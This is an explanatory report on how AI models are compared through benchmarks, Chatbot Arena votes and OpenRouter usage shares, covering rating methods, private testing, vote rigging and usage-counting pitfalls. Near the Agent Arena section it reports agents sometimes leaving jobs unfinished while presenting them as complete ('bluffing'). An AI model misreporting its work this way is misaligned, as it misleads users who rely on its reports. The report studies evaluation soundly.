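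The Remote Labor Index covers a wider range of work, including architecture, video and web apps. Its human judges compare an AI's work on real freelance projects with work by paid professionals. When the benchmark came out, the best AI agent matched or beat the professional on 2.5% of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives later results of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. The newer tests used better harnesses, so the increase may not come entirely from the models.

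Even a high score on the Remote Labor Index wouldn't show that AI could replace a freelancer. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) examined the index and two other benchmarks of professional work. They expect progress on all three to go along with real usefulness, but point out that the tasks are well defined and mostly self-contained. A freelancer may also have to find out what a client wants and deal with changes halfway through a project.

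METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, found a similar gap in AI research. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. When METR had models design new tests for AI models, its staff didn't consider any of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, although they continued to improve quickly on tasks that a program could check.

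These results cast more doubt on what a high score means than on which models are strongest. Fable 5.1 and Astra, the top two models in Epoch AI's October test, were also the top two in Lee's ECI comparison. A benchmark can rank models in roughly the right order and still make them seem able to do more work without help than they can.

### The case for benchmarks

The strongest argument for benchmarks is that the tester controls the conditions. Artificial Analysis gives models the same tasks, with consistent prompts and grading rules, so a cheap model can't score higher just because more people can afford it. Other people can also check the work. For the tests it runs itself, Epoch AI publishes the models' answers and shows how it scored each one.

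Benchmarks can also use questions with known answers. If a model gives a false but convincing answer to one of the 3,000 questions in AA-Omniscience, the grader can check it against the correct answer, which a user who doesn't know that answer can't do.

Testers can also create situations that are rare or dangerous in ordinary use. AutomationBench-AA has guardrails, conditions that a model must not violate while it works. A model that completes every part of a task but violates one guardrail gets no credit. A user might see only the finished work and not notice the violation. OpenAI created a new test for GPT-6 Astra based on an earlier incident involving Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. The test was meant to show how well Astra understood what users wanted and restrained its own behavior.

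Security benchmarks such as ExploitBench let testers measure dangerous skills without waiting for someone to use them in an attack. They can only cover dangers their designers have thought of, but testers can repeat a dangerous situation hundreds of times before a model's release, while in ordinary use it might happen only once and go unrecorded.

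## What does a blind vote between two answers measure, and what distorts it?

Visitors to an arena write the prompts and judge the answers. This gives the arena a constant supply of new questions, but it also means that a model's rating depends partly on who visits, what they ask and what they like.

### From votes to ratings

Arena calls each comparison between two models a battle, and visitors can also vote for a tie. Ranking models by the share of battles they win would favor those that met weak opponents, so Arena uses the Bradley-Terry model, a method from 1952 for ranking competitors from paired comparisons. It gives each AI model i a rating Rᵢ and assumes that only the difference between two ratings affects who wins:

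P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rⱼ − Rᵢ)/400))

Excluding ties, a model rated 400 points above another should win about 91% of the votes between them. A 100-point lead corresponds to about 64%, and an 11-point lead to about 52%.

Fitting the model means finding the ratings that make the recorded votes most probable. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues describe the ratings in *Chatbot Arena* as coefficients of a logistic regression, a standard method for predicting which of two outcomes will occur. Suppose model A wins 64 of 100 votes against B, B wins 64 of 100 against C, and A never meets C. The fitted ratings place A 100 points above B and B 100 points above C, which implies that A would beat C about 76% of the time. Arena can therefore rank hundreds of models without comparing every pair.

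That prediction assumes that one number is enough to describe a model. If A is better at code and C is better at poetry, the result depends on what people ask, which changes over time. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that the share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. A model that writes good Russian could have climbed the ranking during that time without improving.

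Retired models are a harder problem, because they stop collecting votes while the prompts keep changing. Singh and colleagues simulated 2,000 battles among four models, with one kind of task gradually replacing another. Withdrawing one model halfway through changed the ranking of the models that stayed. The simulation used invented win rates, so it can't show how much this affects the real arena. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the site has given more weight since July 2025 to battles between models that appear less often. This corrects for unequal numbers of votes, but a retired model still has no votes on newer prompts.

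### What the voter judges

A vote is a stated preference about one pair of answers. The voter pays nothing to vote, doesn't have to use the winning answer and may never find out whether it was correct. For example, someone can vote for the clearer of two explanations of a tax rule without having to file a tax return based on that explanation.

Blind votes have an advantage over purchases as evidence of quality, because voters who don't know which models they are comparing can't be swayed by reputation or price. Some visitors try to find out by asking the models, but Arena filters out these conversations, which account for less than 4% of votes.

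Blind votes work best for qualities people can see, such as the tone of a letter, and less well when an answer needs checking. Voters may also like a model for agreeing with them. In July 2026, Arena launched a ranking that combines votes with factual accuracy. Software picks out claims that a web search can confirm or refute, and several automated checks then test each one. Arena labeled more than two million claims this way and gives accuracy a default weight of 25%, enough to keep an inaccurate model from reaching the top. In *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards*, Arena warns that the checks are very pedantic and may not always match what is most useful to people. Still, the need for this adjustment suggests that voters don't reliably penalize false claims.

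The prompts are also an odd sample of what people want from AI. Singh and colleagues cite a set of 33,000 arena conversations in which dozens of questions mentioned *Star Trek* and none mentioned Chaucer. When they wrote, the arena limited prompts to 12,000 characters, which ruled out many tasks involving long documents.

### Length and formatting

Voters tend to favor longer answers and those with headings, lists and bold text. This is partly reasonable, because a longer answer may include more of what the reader needs. But a developer can train a model to write longer, more formatted answers without making them more accurate.

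Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, who worked on the arena, described a correction called style control in *Does Style Matter?* (2024). It adds style to the Bradley-Terry model as another possible reason for each vote:

ln(P / (1 − P)) = (ln 10 / 400) × (R_A − R_B) + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + …

P is the chance that model A wins. Each z measures how much more of one feature, such as length or the number of lists, A's answer has than B's. The regression estimates each γ, the effect of that feature on votes, together with the ratings. If longer answers win more often than the models' ratings predict, the γ for length is positive and the ratings no longer include that advantage.

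For example, suppose A and B are equally good, but A's longer answers add 0.1 to the logarithm of its odds of winning. A would win 52.5% of the votes. The ordinary model would rate it 17 points above B, while style control would give both the same rating.

In the 2024 analysis, length had by far the largest effect. Correcting for style lowered GPT-4o mini and Grok 2 mini, two small models, and raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Style may therefore partly explain why Karpathy found that the arena ranked Claude 3.5 too low.

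Style control works only as far as style and substance are separate. If a model's answers are long because they are thorough, the correction takes away some credit the model deserves. Style control also covers only features that software can count, so a confident tone or a compliment to the user can still win votes. Style also affects votes differently across tasks. In August 2025, Arena noticed this with search answers and returned to the ordinary Bradley-Terry model for that ranking while it studied why.

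Arena has since used the same method to correct other biases. In May 2026 it began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into battles partway through. In these battles, voters favored the answer on the left. They also favored models from the same company as the model that had written the earlier answers. Arena added a regression term for each bias.

### Testing many versions and publishing one

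In April 2025, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick entered the arena in second place, but voters saw a different version from the one Meta had released for download. The arena published more than 2,000 of the model's battles and, in a statement that Willison (2025) quoted, said Meta should have made clearer that the version in the arena was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". According to press reports at the time, the released version ranked 32nd when the arena added it.

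*The Leaderboard Illusion* appeared later that month. It was the source of the accusation that large companies could test many versions in private and publish only the best. Singh and colleagues used records of two million battles, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. They also collected a separate sample of battles to identify unreleased models, and found 27 from Meta in the run-up to Llama 4 and 10 from Google. Eight of the 13 authors worked for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and the paper discloses that some of them had submitted models.

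Picking the highest of many scores produces the same winner's curse that affects benchmarks. Singh and colleagues simulated this and found a gain of about 50 points from testing 20 versions, although a summary in the same paper gives about 100 points from 10. Arena replied that the simulated gain depended on an arbitrary choice of how much the versions' scores varied. It estimated the real effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes arrive.

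A rough calculation supports the arena's figure if the gain comes only from luck. Between evenly matched models, one rating point is worth about 0.144 percentage points of win rate. With 3,000 votes, the standard error of a win rate is 0.5/√3,000, or 0.91 percentage points, which is about 6.3 rating points. The best of 50 equally good versions would score about 2.25 standard errors too high on average, or 14 points. If the arena then pooled that version's votes with 27,000 new ones, this overestimate would fall to about 1.4 points.

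A temporary gain of 11 points can move a model up several places near the top of the text ranking. In the week to September 6, 2026, the top ten models were within about 15 points of each other, according to IT之家. Gemini 3.8 Flash was eighth with 1494 points, and 11 more would have tied it for second.

The larger problem is that companies test versions that really differ. A company that picks the version with the highest score is selecting partly for luck and partly for real appeal to arena voters, and new votes will correct only for the luck. If the true ratings of 27 versions had a standard deviation of 10 points, the best would be about 20 points above their average, no matter how many votes it received.

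Arena sees this as a benefit, arguing that any sizable gain must come from improving the model and that a good benchmark should help companies find their best model. That is true if arena voters want the same things as everyone else. But Meta released a different version of Llama 4 from the one that ranked second in the arena.

Singh and colleagues also tried private testing. They entered two identical copies of Cohere's Aya Vision 8B, which scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models ranked between them. Arena replied that the copies' margins of error overlapped, so the difference was ordinary noise. That is correct, but a company that publishes only its higher score benefits from this noise. Two different versions of the larger Aya Vision 32B scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them. Testing different versions is closer to what a company would do, but two versions with wide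 margins of error can't show how large the usual gain is.

The two sides also disagreed about whether the practice was secret. Singh and colleagues called it an undisclosed policy that benefited a few companies. Arena replied that its rules for testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024, that any developer could test under them, and that it had tested nine such models for Cohere since January 2025. The public rules weaken the charge of secrecy, but Arena also promised that a future policy would explicitly allow multiple versions, which suggests the existing one didn't. Cohere's tests are weak evidence of equal access, because Singh and colleagues say the company had never tested privately before entering models for their study.

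### Unequal access to prompts and votes

Battles also give developers data, because a company can often see what people asked its model. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI received 20.4% of all arena data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%.

Arena also disputed the figure of 8.8% for open-source models, saying that open models made up 40.9% of the total. Most of this disagreement is about definitions, because Singh and colleagues count fully open-source models separately from those whose developers release only the weights. The two groups add up to 38.6%, close to Arena's number. Neither figure changes the finding that two companies received about 40% of the data.

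LMArena said it showed some models more often because new models need votes quickly and visitors want to try the best ones. These reasons explain much of the imbalance, but the models shown more often still had an advantage. On their busiest days, single models from Google and OpenAI took part in up to 34% of battles, compared with 3.3% for the small developer Reka.

To measure how much training on arena data helps, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small Cohere model in the same way, except that arena conversations made up 0%, 30% or 70% of the training data. They then had GPT-4o choose between each copy's answers and those of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the arena.

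| Arena share of training data | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell slightly as scores on ArenaHard rose, so the arena data didn't make the model better at everything. The data may have helped with ArenaHard partly because visitors often ask similar things. In Cohere's records, 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January.

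The paper describes the rise from 23.5% to 49.9% as a relative gain of 112%. Arena objected that ArenaHard is a fixed test with an AI judge and no human votes, so the result doesn't show a gain of that size in the arena itself. The objection is sound because, although ArenaHard scores correlate closely with arena ratings across many models, a model trained on arena data could learn to score well with an AI judge without pleasing people as much. The experiment is good evidence that arena data helps with arena-style prompts, but it doesn't show how many places a company could gain in the ranking.

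### How few votes decide first place

When the leading models have close scores, a few votes can change their order. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) found that removing two votes from a set of about 57,000 changed the top model on Chatbot Arena. They had searched for the votes with the most influence on the results, so removing two at random would be very unlikely to do the same.

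Deliberate manipulation takes more effort. In *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) used about 1.7 million past votes to simulate an attack. They found that a few hundred dishonest votes could raise a chosen model's rank. The attacker didn't need to vote in that model's own battles, because Bradley-Terry ratings are all linked and lowering a rival's rating can be enough.

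In the ranking from early September 2026, Claude Fable 5 led with 1507 points from 27,189 votes, two points ahead of Claude Opus 4.6. Two points correspond to about 0.29 percentage points of win rate, so turning roughly 78 of Fable 5's wins into losses would have removed its lead. Even without such changes, the votes hadn't established which model was better, because both had margins of error of at least four points.

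Arena has tried to make manipulation harder. Since July 2025 it has limited how often the most common prompts can count, which removes around 10% of votes. In September 2025 it began removing votes cast by people whose voting patterns were statistically unusual. These filters should catch careless voters and crude attacks, but an attacker who votes honestly most of the time would be harder to detect.

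### New rules and new owners

Singh and colleagues asked Arena to publish every score, including those of private versions, and to limit how many versions a company could test at once, suggesting a maximum of three. Arena's policy as of April 30, 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, includes neither change. Companies can still test multiple unreleased versions, limited only by the site's capacity, and Arena still gives them the results privately.

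Other changes do address the criticism. When a company releases a model that it tested anonymously, Arena labels the score "preliminary" until the model has enough new votes. This deals with the part of the gain that comes from luck. Nobody can stop the test of a public model partway through to avoid a bad score. Arena also keeps a public list of retired models. Singh and colleagues had found that 205 of the 243 models were effectively inactive, although the arena officially listed only 47 as retired.

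Arena has weakened its commitment to publishing data. LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, an earlier version of the rules, promised to release all the votes behind the public leaderboard from July 2025. The 2026 policy says only that Arena releases "a fraction" of its data. It also says anyone can use this data to audit the leaderboard, but auditors can check only the votes Arena releases.

The organization behind the site has also changed from a Berkeley project into a company, worth $1.7 billion by January 2026, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Its investors include Andreessen Horowitz, which co-produced the OpenRouter usage study. In October 2026, Arena announced another $200 million in funding at a valuation of $3.1 billion.

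Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, reported in June that Arena's paid evaluation service was bringing in revenue at a rate of $100 million a year. Arena therefore earns money from evaluating models while publishing a ranking that can affect their sales. Cohere had a stake in the 2025 dispute, and Arena now has a stake in how outsiders see its ranking. This isn't evidence that Arena favors its customers, but it gives outsiders a good reason to want the full voting data.

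### Arenas for real tasks

Arena has also added rankings for work that a short chat can't represent well. Its coding arena has covered complete web applications since July 2026, and its document arena uses PDF files that visitors upload. A working web page is easier to judge than a description of one, because voters can click on it and see what breaks. This may be one reason front-end ratings are much more spread out than ratings for chat about software.

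Agent Arena, which opened in June 2026, doesn't use votes between two answers. People give an AI agent a job, such as fixing a program or researching a company, and Arena assigns a model to it at random. In one week, Arena recorded 160,480 of these tasks, of which 17.5% involved writing code. The first version of the ranking used five signals:

- whether the user marked the task as a success
- whether the user praised the work more than they complained about it
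- whether the agent fixed mistakes after the user pointed them out
- how quickly it recovered from failed computer commands
- whether it tried to use tools that didn't exist

For each signal, Arena compares a model's average result with the average across all models. If users marked 70% of one model's tasks as successes and the overall average was 60%, that model's effect would be +10 percentage points. The overall score is the average of these effects across all signals. On August 13, 2026, Arena (2026) listed Claude Opus 5 at +12.19% and $1.78 per task, and GPT-5.6 Sol at +10.86% and $1.38.

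In ordinary usage records, a strong model may fail more often than a weak one because developers give it their hardest jobs. Agent Arena assigns models at random, so each model should get a similar mix of jobs and users, and differences in the results are more likely to come from the models.

The signals can still be misleading. Until September 30, Arena scored how well a model responded to corrections without giving credit to models that needed fewer of them. A model that made more mistakes had more chances to earn points for fixing them. Arena now scores every turn it can judge. In October it also changed its score for computer commands, which had given no credit to a model that ran them without errors.

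*Computer Agent Arena* also applied blind voting to agents, in this case ones that operate a computer for the user. It collected 2,201 votes on 12 agents, in settings that included unclear instructions and tasks across several apps, and found that existing benchmarks gave substantially different results from users' evaluations.

These arenas come much closer to real work than a vote on a single answer, but they don't show what people would choose for themselves. Because models are assigned at random, users can't pick one for its price, stay with it out of habit or leave it after a bad week. The sample is still limited to people who decided to use Arena. Users also give their approval soon after the work is done, before some faults appear. Arena found that agents occasionally left part of a job unfinished and presented it as complete, which it calls "bluffing". A user who believes the agent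 may mark that task as a success.

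## What does a usage share count, and whose use does it miss?

Unlike Agent Arena's results, usage figures record which models people choose for themselves. But a model's share of usage depends on the unit counted and on whose use the total includes.

### Five ways to count the same work

Suppose model A completes 100 tasks at 10,000 tokens each, and model B completes 300 tasks at 2,000 tokens each. A ranks higher by tokens, with 1,000,000 to B's 600,000, even though B completes three-quarters of the tasks. The table adds invented figures for requests, users and prices.

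| Unit | Model A | Model B | Leader's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 1,000,000 | 600,000 | A, 62.5% |
| Tasks | 100 | 300 | B, 75% |
| Requests | 800 (8 per task) | 300 (1 per task) | A, 73% |
| Users | 10 | 60 | B, 86% |
| Spending | $0.50 ($0.50 per million tokens) | $1.80 ($3 per million tokens) | B, 78% |

A token total is the product of four quantities:

tokens = users × tasks per user × requests per task × tokens per request

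A model's popularity mainly affects the first two. The last two also go up when the work is harder, the model is wordier or the software around it is wasteful.

Counting requests removes the effect of length. According to OpenRouter, the US standards agency NIST measured how widely a model had spread by counting requests, and cited 97.5 million within four weeks. But an agent may send dozens of requests for a job that a chatbot handles in one.

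In the week of October 19 to 25, 2026, the Chinese company MiniMax had a much larger share of OpenRouter's tokens than of its text requests. Its M3.1 Flash model, then free, processed 13.7 trillion tokens, according to DoNews' *周Token消耗榜丨DeepSeek独占平台四分之一，三位匿名模型“转正”后走向分化*. That was about 7% of the platform's total. All of MiniMax's models together received 2.0% of text requests, so an average request to M3.1 Flash used at least three times as many tokens as the platform's average.

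Spending shows that someone thought the work was worth paying for, but it gives more weight to expensive models and none to free use. It can also grow at a very different rate from token use. EconoTimes' *OpenRouter Paid Token Use Rose 44-Fold as Average Prices Fell* (2026) reports that paid tokens grew 44-fold between the weeks of January 5 and November 16, while spending grew only 7.6-fold because the average price per token fell by 83%.

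A count of users gives each person equal weight, so someone who asks one question a month counts as much as someone who works with a model all day.

### Reasoning, agents and repeated text

Two models can split the same paragraph into different numbers of tokens. Models that reason before answering also produce tokens that the user may never read, and OpenRouter counts these as output.

Most tokens, however, are input, the text that people or software send to a model. Aubakirova and colleagues found that the average prompt grew from about 1,500 tokens to more than 6,000 between early 2024 and late 2025, while the average answer grew from about 150 to 400. By the end of that period, about 94% of the tokens in an average request were input. Programming requests often had more than 20,000 input tokens, so one could count as much as several ordinary questions.

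Agents add far more. An agent usually calls a model once per step, and each call includes the instructions and the record of earlier steps. SaaStr's *Agents Just Passed Humans in Token Usage* notes that each call also carries descriptions of the tools the agent can use. If the first call has S input tokens, each step adds d more and the job takes k steps, then:

total input = kS + dk(k − 1)/2

If a model starts with a prompt of 10,000 tokens (S), adds 1,000 tokens at each step (d) and takes 20 steps (k), it uses 390,000 input tokens in total, although its longest prompt has only 29,000. A model that needs 40 steps for the same job uses 1,180,000, about three times as many, and this inefficiency raises its place in a token ranking.

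Most of this input is repeated. In the 20-step example, 361,000 of the 390,000 tokens had already appeared in an earlier call. AI companies can cache repeated text, which means storing the results of processing it, and charge less when it appears again. eWeek's *AI Agents Use 5 Times More LLM Tokens Than Humans* reports that about 85% of agents' usage involved cached input. It lists GPT-5.6 Sol at $4.00 per million ordinary input tokens and $0.40 per million cached ones. If 85% of the input is cached, the average price is $0.94 per million, less than a quarter of the ordinary price. A spending estimate that multiplies tokens by list prices can therefore be several times too high.

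Cached tokens also account for much of the recent growth in usage. Agents' token use on OpenRouter grew about fourteenfold between February and August 2026. According to PPC Land's *Agents burn 5x more tokens than humans as Zapier traffic drops*, nearly all of the growth relative to human use came from cached tokens.

OpenRouter labels each key, the code that identifies an account or app, as human, mixed or agentic. In October 2026, agentic keys accounted for 76% of the platform's 790 trillion tokens, up from 8% a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Agentic-Labeled Keys Accounted for 76% of OpenRouter's October Token Volume* (2026). A developer may choose a model once and then leave an agent running for months, so a single decision can add millions of tokens to that model's count.

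### How OpenRouter produces its figures

OpenRouter builds its rankings from metadata, such as the number of tokens in each request. OpenRouter's *Data API* excludes requests that users or apps keep private and traffic under "zero data retention", an arrangement in which nobody stores the prompts. Hospitals and law firms have good reasons to want this arrangement, so the published data probably underrepresent sensitive work.

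Metadata don't show what people use a model for, so OpenRouter runs about 0.25% of prompts and answers through a Google text classifier, which assigns topics such as programming or translation. A billion requests would give a sample of 2.5 million, so random sampling error is tiny, but systematic errors could be much larger. The classifier reads at most the first 1,000 characters of a prompt, or about 4% of a typical 6,000-token prompt in English. An agent's prompt often begins with standing instructions, so the label may describe the agent rather than the job it is doing.

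OpenRouter's accounts of whether users consent to having their prompts classified also differ. The paper by Aubakirova and colleagues says users agree to classification in return for a discount. OpenRouter's documentation from December 2026 puts the discount at 1%, but also says the company samples prompts from users who haven't agreed and stores those results anonymously. The practice may have changed in the year between the two. The difference affects who is in the sample, and people who accept a 1% discount for sharing their prompts may do different work from those who refuse it.

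In the 2025 data, roleplay made up about 52% of the tokens that open-weight models processed. This category includes interactive stories, games and conversations with fictional characters. Open-weight models handled about a third of all tokens by late 2025, so their roleplay was roughly 17% of the platform's total.

The 52% also depends on how adult content is classified. The paper counts it as roleplay, while the web version of the study lists it separately. Adult content made up 15.4% of roleplay tokens across all models. If the proportion was the same for open-weight models, leaving it out would lower their roleplay share to about 44%.

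Roleplay and casual chat often made up more than two-thirds of DeepSeek's tokens in 2025, while programming and technology made up more than 80% of Anthropic's. A change in the two companies' relative shares could therefore come from growing demand for stories or code, even if people still preferred the same models for each. Someone who enjoys a model's stories also learns little about whether it would answer a tax question correctly.

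In September 2026, OpenRouter's rankings page had a section on what the rankings do not establish, which began, "These rankings measure adoption, not quality."

### What part of all use passes through OpenRouter?

Chris Clark, OpenRouter's chief operating officer, put the platform's share at roughly 1% of global use in June 2026, when it was processing about 28 trillion tokens a week. SaaStr's account of his talk doesn't explain how he got this figure, but the figure is plausible given how many tokens larger companies were processing a few months earlier.

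In late 2025, OpenRouter processed just over 1 trillion tokens a day. OpenAI's API (application programming interface, the connection through which other companies' software uses its models) averaged 8.6 trillion a day in October, according to Aubakirova and colleagues. Tunguz reports in *Data Analysis* that Google processed 1.3 quadrillion tokens that month, or about 42 trillion a day. OpenRouter's volume was about 2% of the OpenAI and Google totals combined, which exclude every other company's volume.

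Menlo Ventures, an investor in OpenRouter, gives a much higher estimate in *OpenRouter Now Processes More Than a Quadrillion Tokens a Year*. It put the platform's rate in mid-2026 at about 1.5 quadrillion tokens a year, or 15–30% of Google's. But Google's October 2025 figure works out to 15.6 quadrillion a year, which would make OpenRouter's rate less than 10% of Google's even if Google hadn't grown since. Menlo may have counted only part of Google's use.

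By the week of November 16 to 22, 2026, OpenRouter's volume was 7.5 times what Clark had reported in June. If the 1% estimate was right, OpenRouter's share would now be about 7% if use elsewhere hadn't grown, or still 1% if it had grown just as fast. Other services have grown too, so the true figure is probably above 1% but well below 7%.

Spending also suggests that OpenRouter's share is small. Sacra's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* estimates the platform's annualized revenue at $140 million and its fee at about 5% of what customers spend. That implies customers spend about $2.8 billion a year, or $0.7 billion a quarter. Anthropic alone had revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to a headline in Yicai.

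A sample of a few percent could still be useful if it resembled the rest of the market, but OpenRouter's differs in several ways. 刘 lists four kinds of use that it misses: companies' own APIs, cloud platforms, private installations and consumer products. A bank that negotiates a discount with OpenAI or buys Claude through its cloud supplier has little reason to use a router. OpenRouter's data therefore probably understate large companies' use, especially of models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

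A platform's usage shares don't count open-weight models that people run on their own computers. Aubakirova and colleagues found that models with fewer than 15 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) were losing share on OpenRouter. They acknowledge that total use of these models may still have grown, because people often run them privately. *The Misunderstood Small Model Market* makes the same objection and suggests that much of this uncounted use is for narrow jobs such as translation on a device or processing local data.

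Consumer app users are the largest group of people that these usage shares miss. ChatGPT and Gemini each have about a billion users, although OpenAI counts them by the week and Google by the month, so the two totals aren't directly comparable. OpenRouter had just over 8 million developers in mid-2026, by Menlo's count. Its traffic was also 83% English in the 2025 study, so it is weak evidence of which models people prefer in Hindi or Arabic.

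### How a share can move without a judgment of quality

Free access can make a model popular quickly. In 2026, three Chinese companies put free models on OpenRouter under invented names and identified themselves later. MiniMax's M3.1 Flash, under the name Space Bunny Alpha, processed 46.9 trillion tokens in the 30 days to late October, the third-highest total on OpenRouter. In the first week after the free period ended, it processed 6.23 trillion, about 55% less than in the week before.

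The 45% that remained is better evidence of demand than the original total, but one week is a short test, and later figures varied widely. In the week of November 16 to 22, M3.1 Flash processed 4.29 trillion tokens. 刘 reports this as a rise of more than 461%, which implies less than 0.8 trillion the week before. Some of these swings could occur because some counts combine the free and paid versions and others don't.

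One of the other two anonymous models, Z.ai's GLM 5.3 Flash (formerly Ox Alpha), was second on the platform in the week to November 1. The other, LongCat-2.0, left the top 20 after the delivery company Meituan revealed in late June that it was behind the model. DoNews points out that Meituan didn't rely on OpenRouter as a main sales channel, so the drop isn't clear evidence that users thought the model was bad.

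Free access can also change who uses a model. For most of the period covered by the 2025 study, programming often made up more than 80% of xAI's tokens. Roleplay and academic work grew in late November, around the time some consumer apps began offering xAI's model for free. Users of those apps may not have compared it with any alternative. Bundling has a similar effect. When an office program or coding tool comes with a model already chosen, people who choose the product add to the model's share.

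Default settings can move traffic from one version of a model to another. When DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash 1017, it kept the same API entry point, so developers could switch without changing their code. DoNews attributes much of the new version's growth to this migration. But in the week to November 1, the new version gained about 14.5 trillion tokens while the older V4.1 Flash lost about 3.1 trillion, so migration between the two can explain only about a fifth of that week's gain.

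Defaults can also keep people on an old model. In a newsletter about "version lag", OpenRouter asked why some people were still using Claude Sonnet 4.5. Some may have tested newer models and preferred the old one, while others may never have updated their code, and a usage ranking counts both groups' requests the same way.

Automatic routing removes the user's choice of model. Aubakirova and colleagues described each request in their 2025 data as going to a model the user had selected. But OpenRouter's *Dinner is Served* describes tools called auto-router and pareto-router, which help customers who don't want to compare hundreds of models. Sacra reports that routing has also become a standard feature of coding tools and data platforms. If a router picks models by their benchmark scores, high scores will lead to high usage, so agreement between the two won't be independent evidence that the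 benchmarks are right.

When several companies offer an open-weight model, OpenRouter also chooses which one runs it. It used to send most traffic to the cheapest, but now also considers speed and reliability. The choice of host can affect how well the model seems to work. In a demonstration, Clark sent 213 tool calls (requests to use outside software) to a model at one hosting company and got errors, which disappeared when he switched to another host. A developer who had seen only the first result might have abandoned the model because of a fault in the host's software.

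A single heavy user can change a small ranking. In *Usage charts for my LLM tool against OpenRouter*, Willison (2025) noticed a surge in Qwen3 14B traffic from users of a plugin he had written, and guessed that one person was responsible. The model had processed 480 million tokens in about a month, which is very little for OpenRouter as a whole but enough to stand out among the plugin's users.

Buying a place in the main ranking would cost more, though not much for a large AI company. Reaching tenth place in one week of late October took 5.19 trillion tokens. At GLM 5.3 Flash's listed price of $0.21 per million tokens, they would cost about $1.1 million, or less with caching. A developer that hosted its own model would get most of the money back, because OpenRouter keeps only about 5%, but it would still have to pay for the computing.

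This calculation shows only that the incentive exists. The free periods were public promotions, and they aren't evidence that any company faked or bought traffic. Outsiders would have trouble detecting fake or bought traffic, because OpenRouter's public data give daily totals for models but not the number of customers who produced them.

### What the companies' own reports can add

OpenAI and Anthropic have data on many of the people OpenRouter misses. Aubakirova and colleagues name OpenAI's *How People Use ChatGPT* and Anthropic's research on Claude use across regions and businesses as inspirations for their study. Such reports can show what a company's users do with its models and how that changes over time. Neither report compares rival models, so they can't show whether people would do better with a competitor's model.

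A company's report on its own users could still help correct for OpenRouter's unusual mix of work by supplying a more realistic figure for the share of requests that involve coding. That share can change which model leads. Suppose model A gets 60% of coding requests and 20% of all others, while model B gets 30% and 45%. If half of all requests are for coding, as on a developers' platform, A leads by 40% to 37.5%. If only a tenth are for coding, B leads by 43.5% to 24%.

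This correction assumes that people doing the same kind of work would choose models the same way everywhere. They often can't, because ChatGPT offers only OpenAI's models, and many of its users may never have tried another company's. A company's own figures also don't show whether a user who left switched to a competitor or stopped using AI.

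## What does the choice of a model reveal about its quality?

Even with complete usage records from every AI company, we would not know why people chose the models they did. Economists have long inferred what people want from what they choose, and the limits of this method also apply to choices of AI models.

### From choices to preferences

Paul Samuelson proposed the method in 1938, in *A Note on the Pure Theory of Consumer's Behaviour*. Economists had explained purchases by the satisfaction goods gave people, which nobody could observe. Samuelson started from the purchases instead. If a buyer picks basket A when basket B would have cost no more, the buyer reveals a preference for A. A consistent buyer then never picks B when A would have cost no more. Economists later called this rule the weak axiom of revealed preference.

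The axiom requires only consistency, and a buyer can consistently choose badly. A company that always buys the model with the most famous name satisfies the axiom just as fully as a company that tests 20 models first.

Amartya Sen argued in *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference* (1973) that a choice doesn't show the reasons for it. People follow conventions and act out of duty, so someone who sees only the choice can mistake an obligation for a preference. For example, a programmer at a bank may send every request to one model because the legal department has approved no other. Sen thought economists should also listen to what people say about their motives.

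To read a model's quality from people's choices, an observer has to assume at least four things:

- People know their options and roughly how well each one works.
- Their aims stay the same from one choice to the next.
- Switching to another model costs them little.
- The person who chooses the model bears the results.

OpenRouter's customers meet some of these conditions better than others. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than 650 models had appeared on the platform by December 2025. Few customers can know that many options. *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) describes organizations that wrongly believed using an open model would expose their data to competitors. Aims also change, and a company that moves from marketing copy to programming may switch models without changing its opinion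 of either model.

Switching models is unusually easy on OpenRouter because one interface covers them all. Elsewhere it can be harder. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) lists things that don't move easily between AI companies, such as chat histories, permissions for outside tools and prompts written to suit one model.

Even on a router, when a long conversation moves to another model, the new model has to process all the earlier text again. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Measuring and Charging for Retained Context in Long-Context LLM Services*, using a small model on a laptop. With 65,536 tokens of earlier text in the cache, a request took 0.21 seconds. Without the cache, it took 48.1 seconds and cost 237 times as much to run. At a price of $5 per million tokens, reading that text again would cost a customer about 33 cents,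 which matters little to one person but more to a company with a million open conversations.

The last condition is the hardest to meet. Most of OpenRouter's customers are app developers, who choose the model and pay for it, but the people who use their apps are the ones affected by its answers.

### A choice between two models

Economists often describe choices like these with a logit model. It gives each option j a utility, which is a number for how attractive the option is to a buyer:

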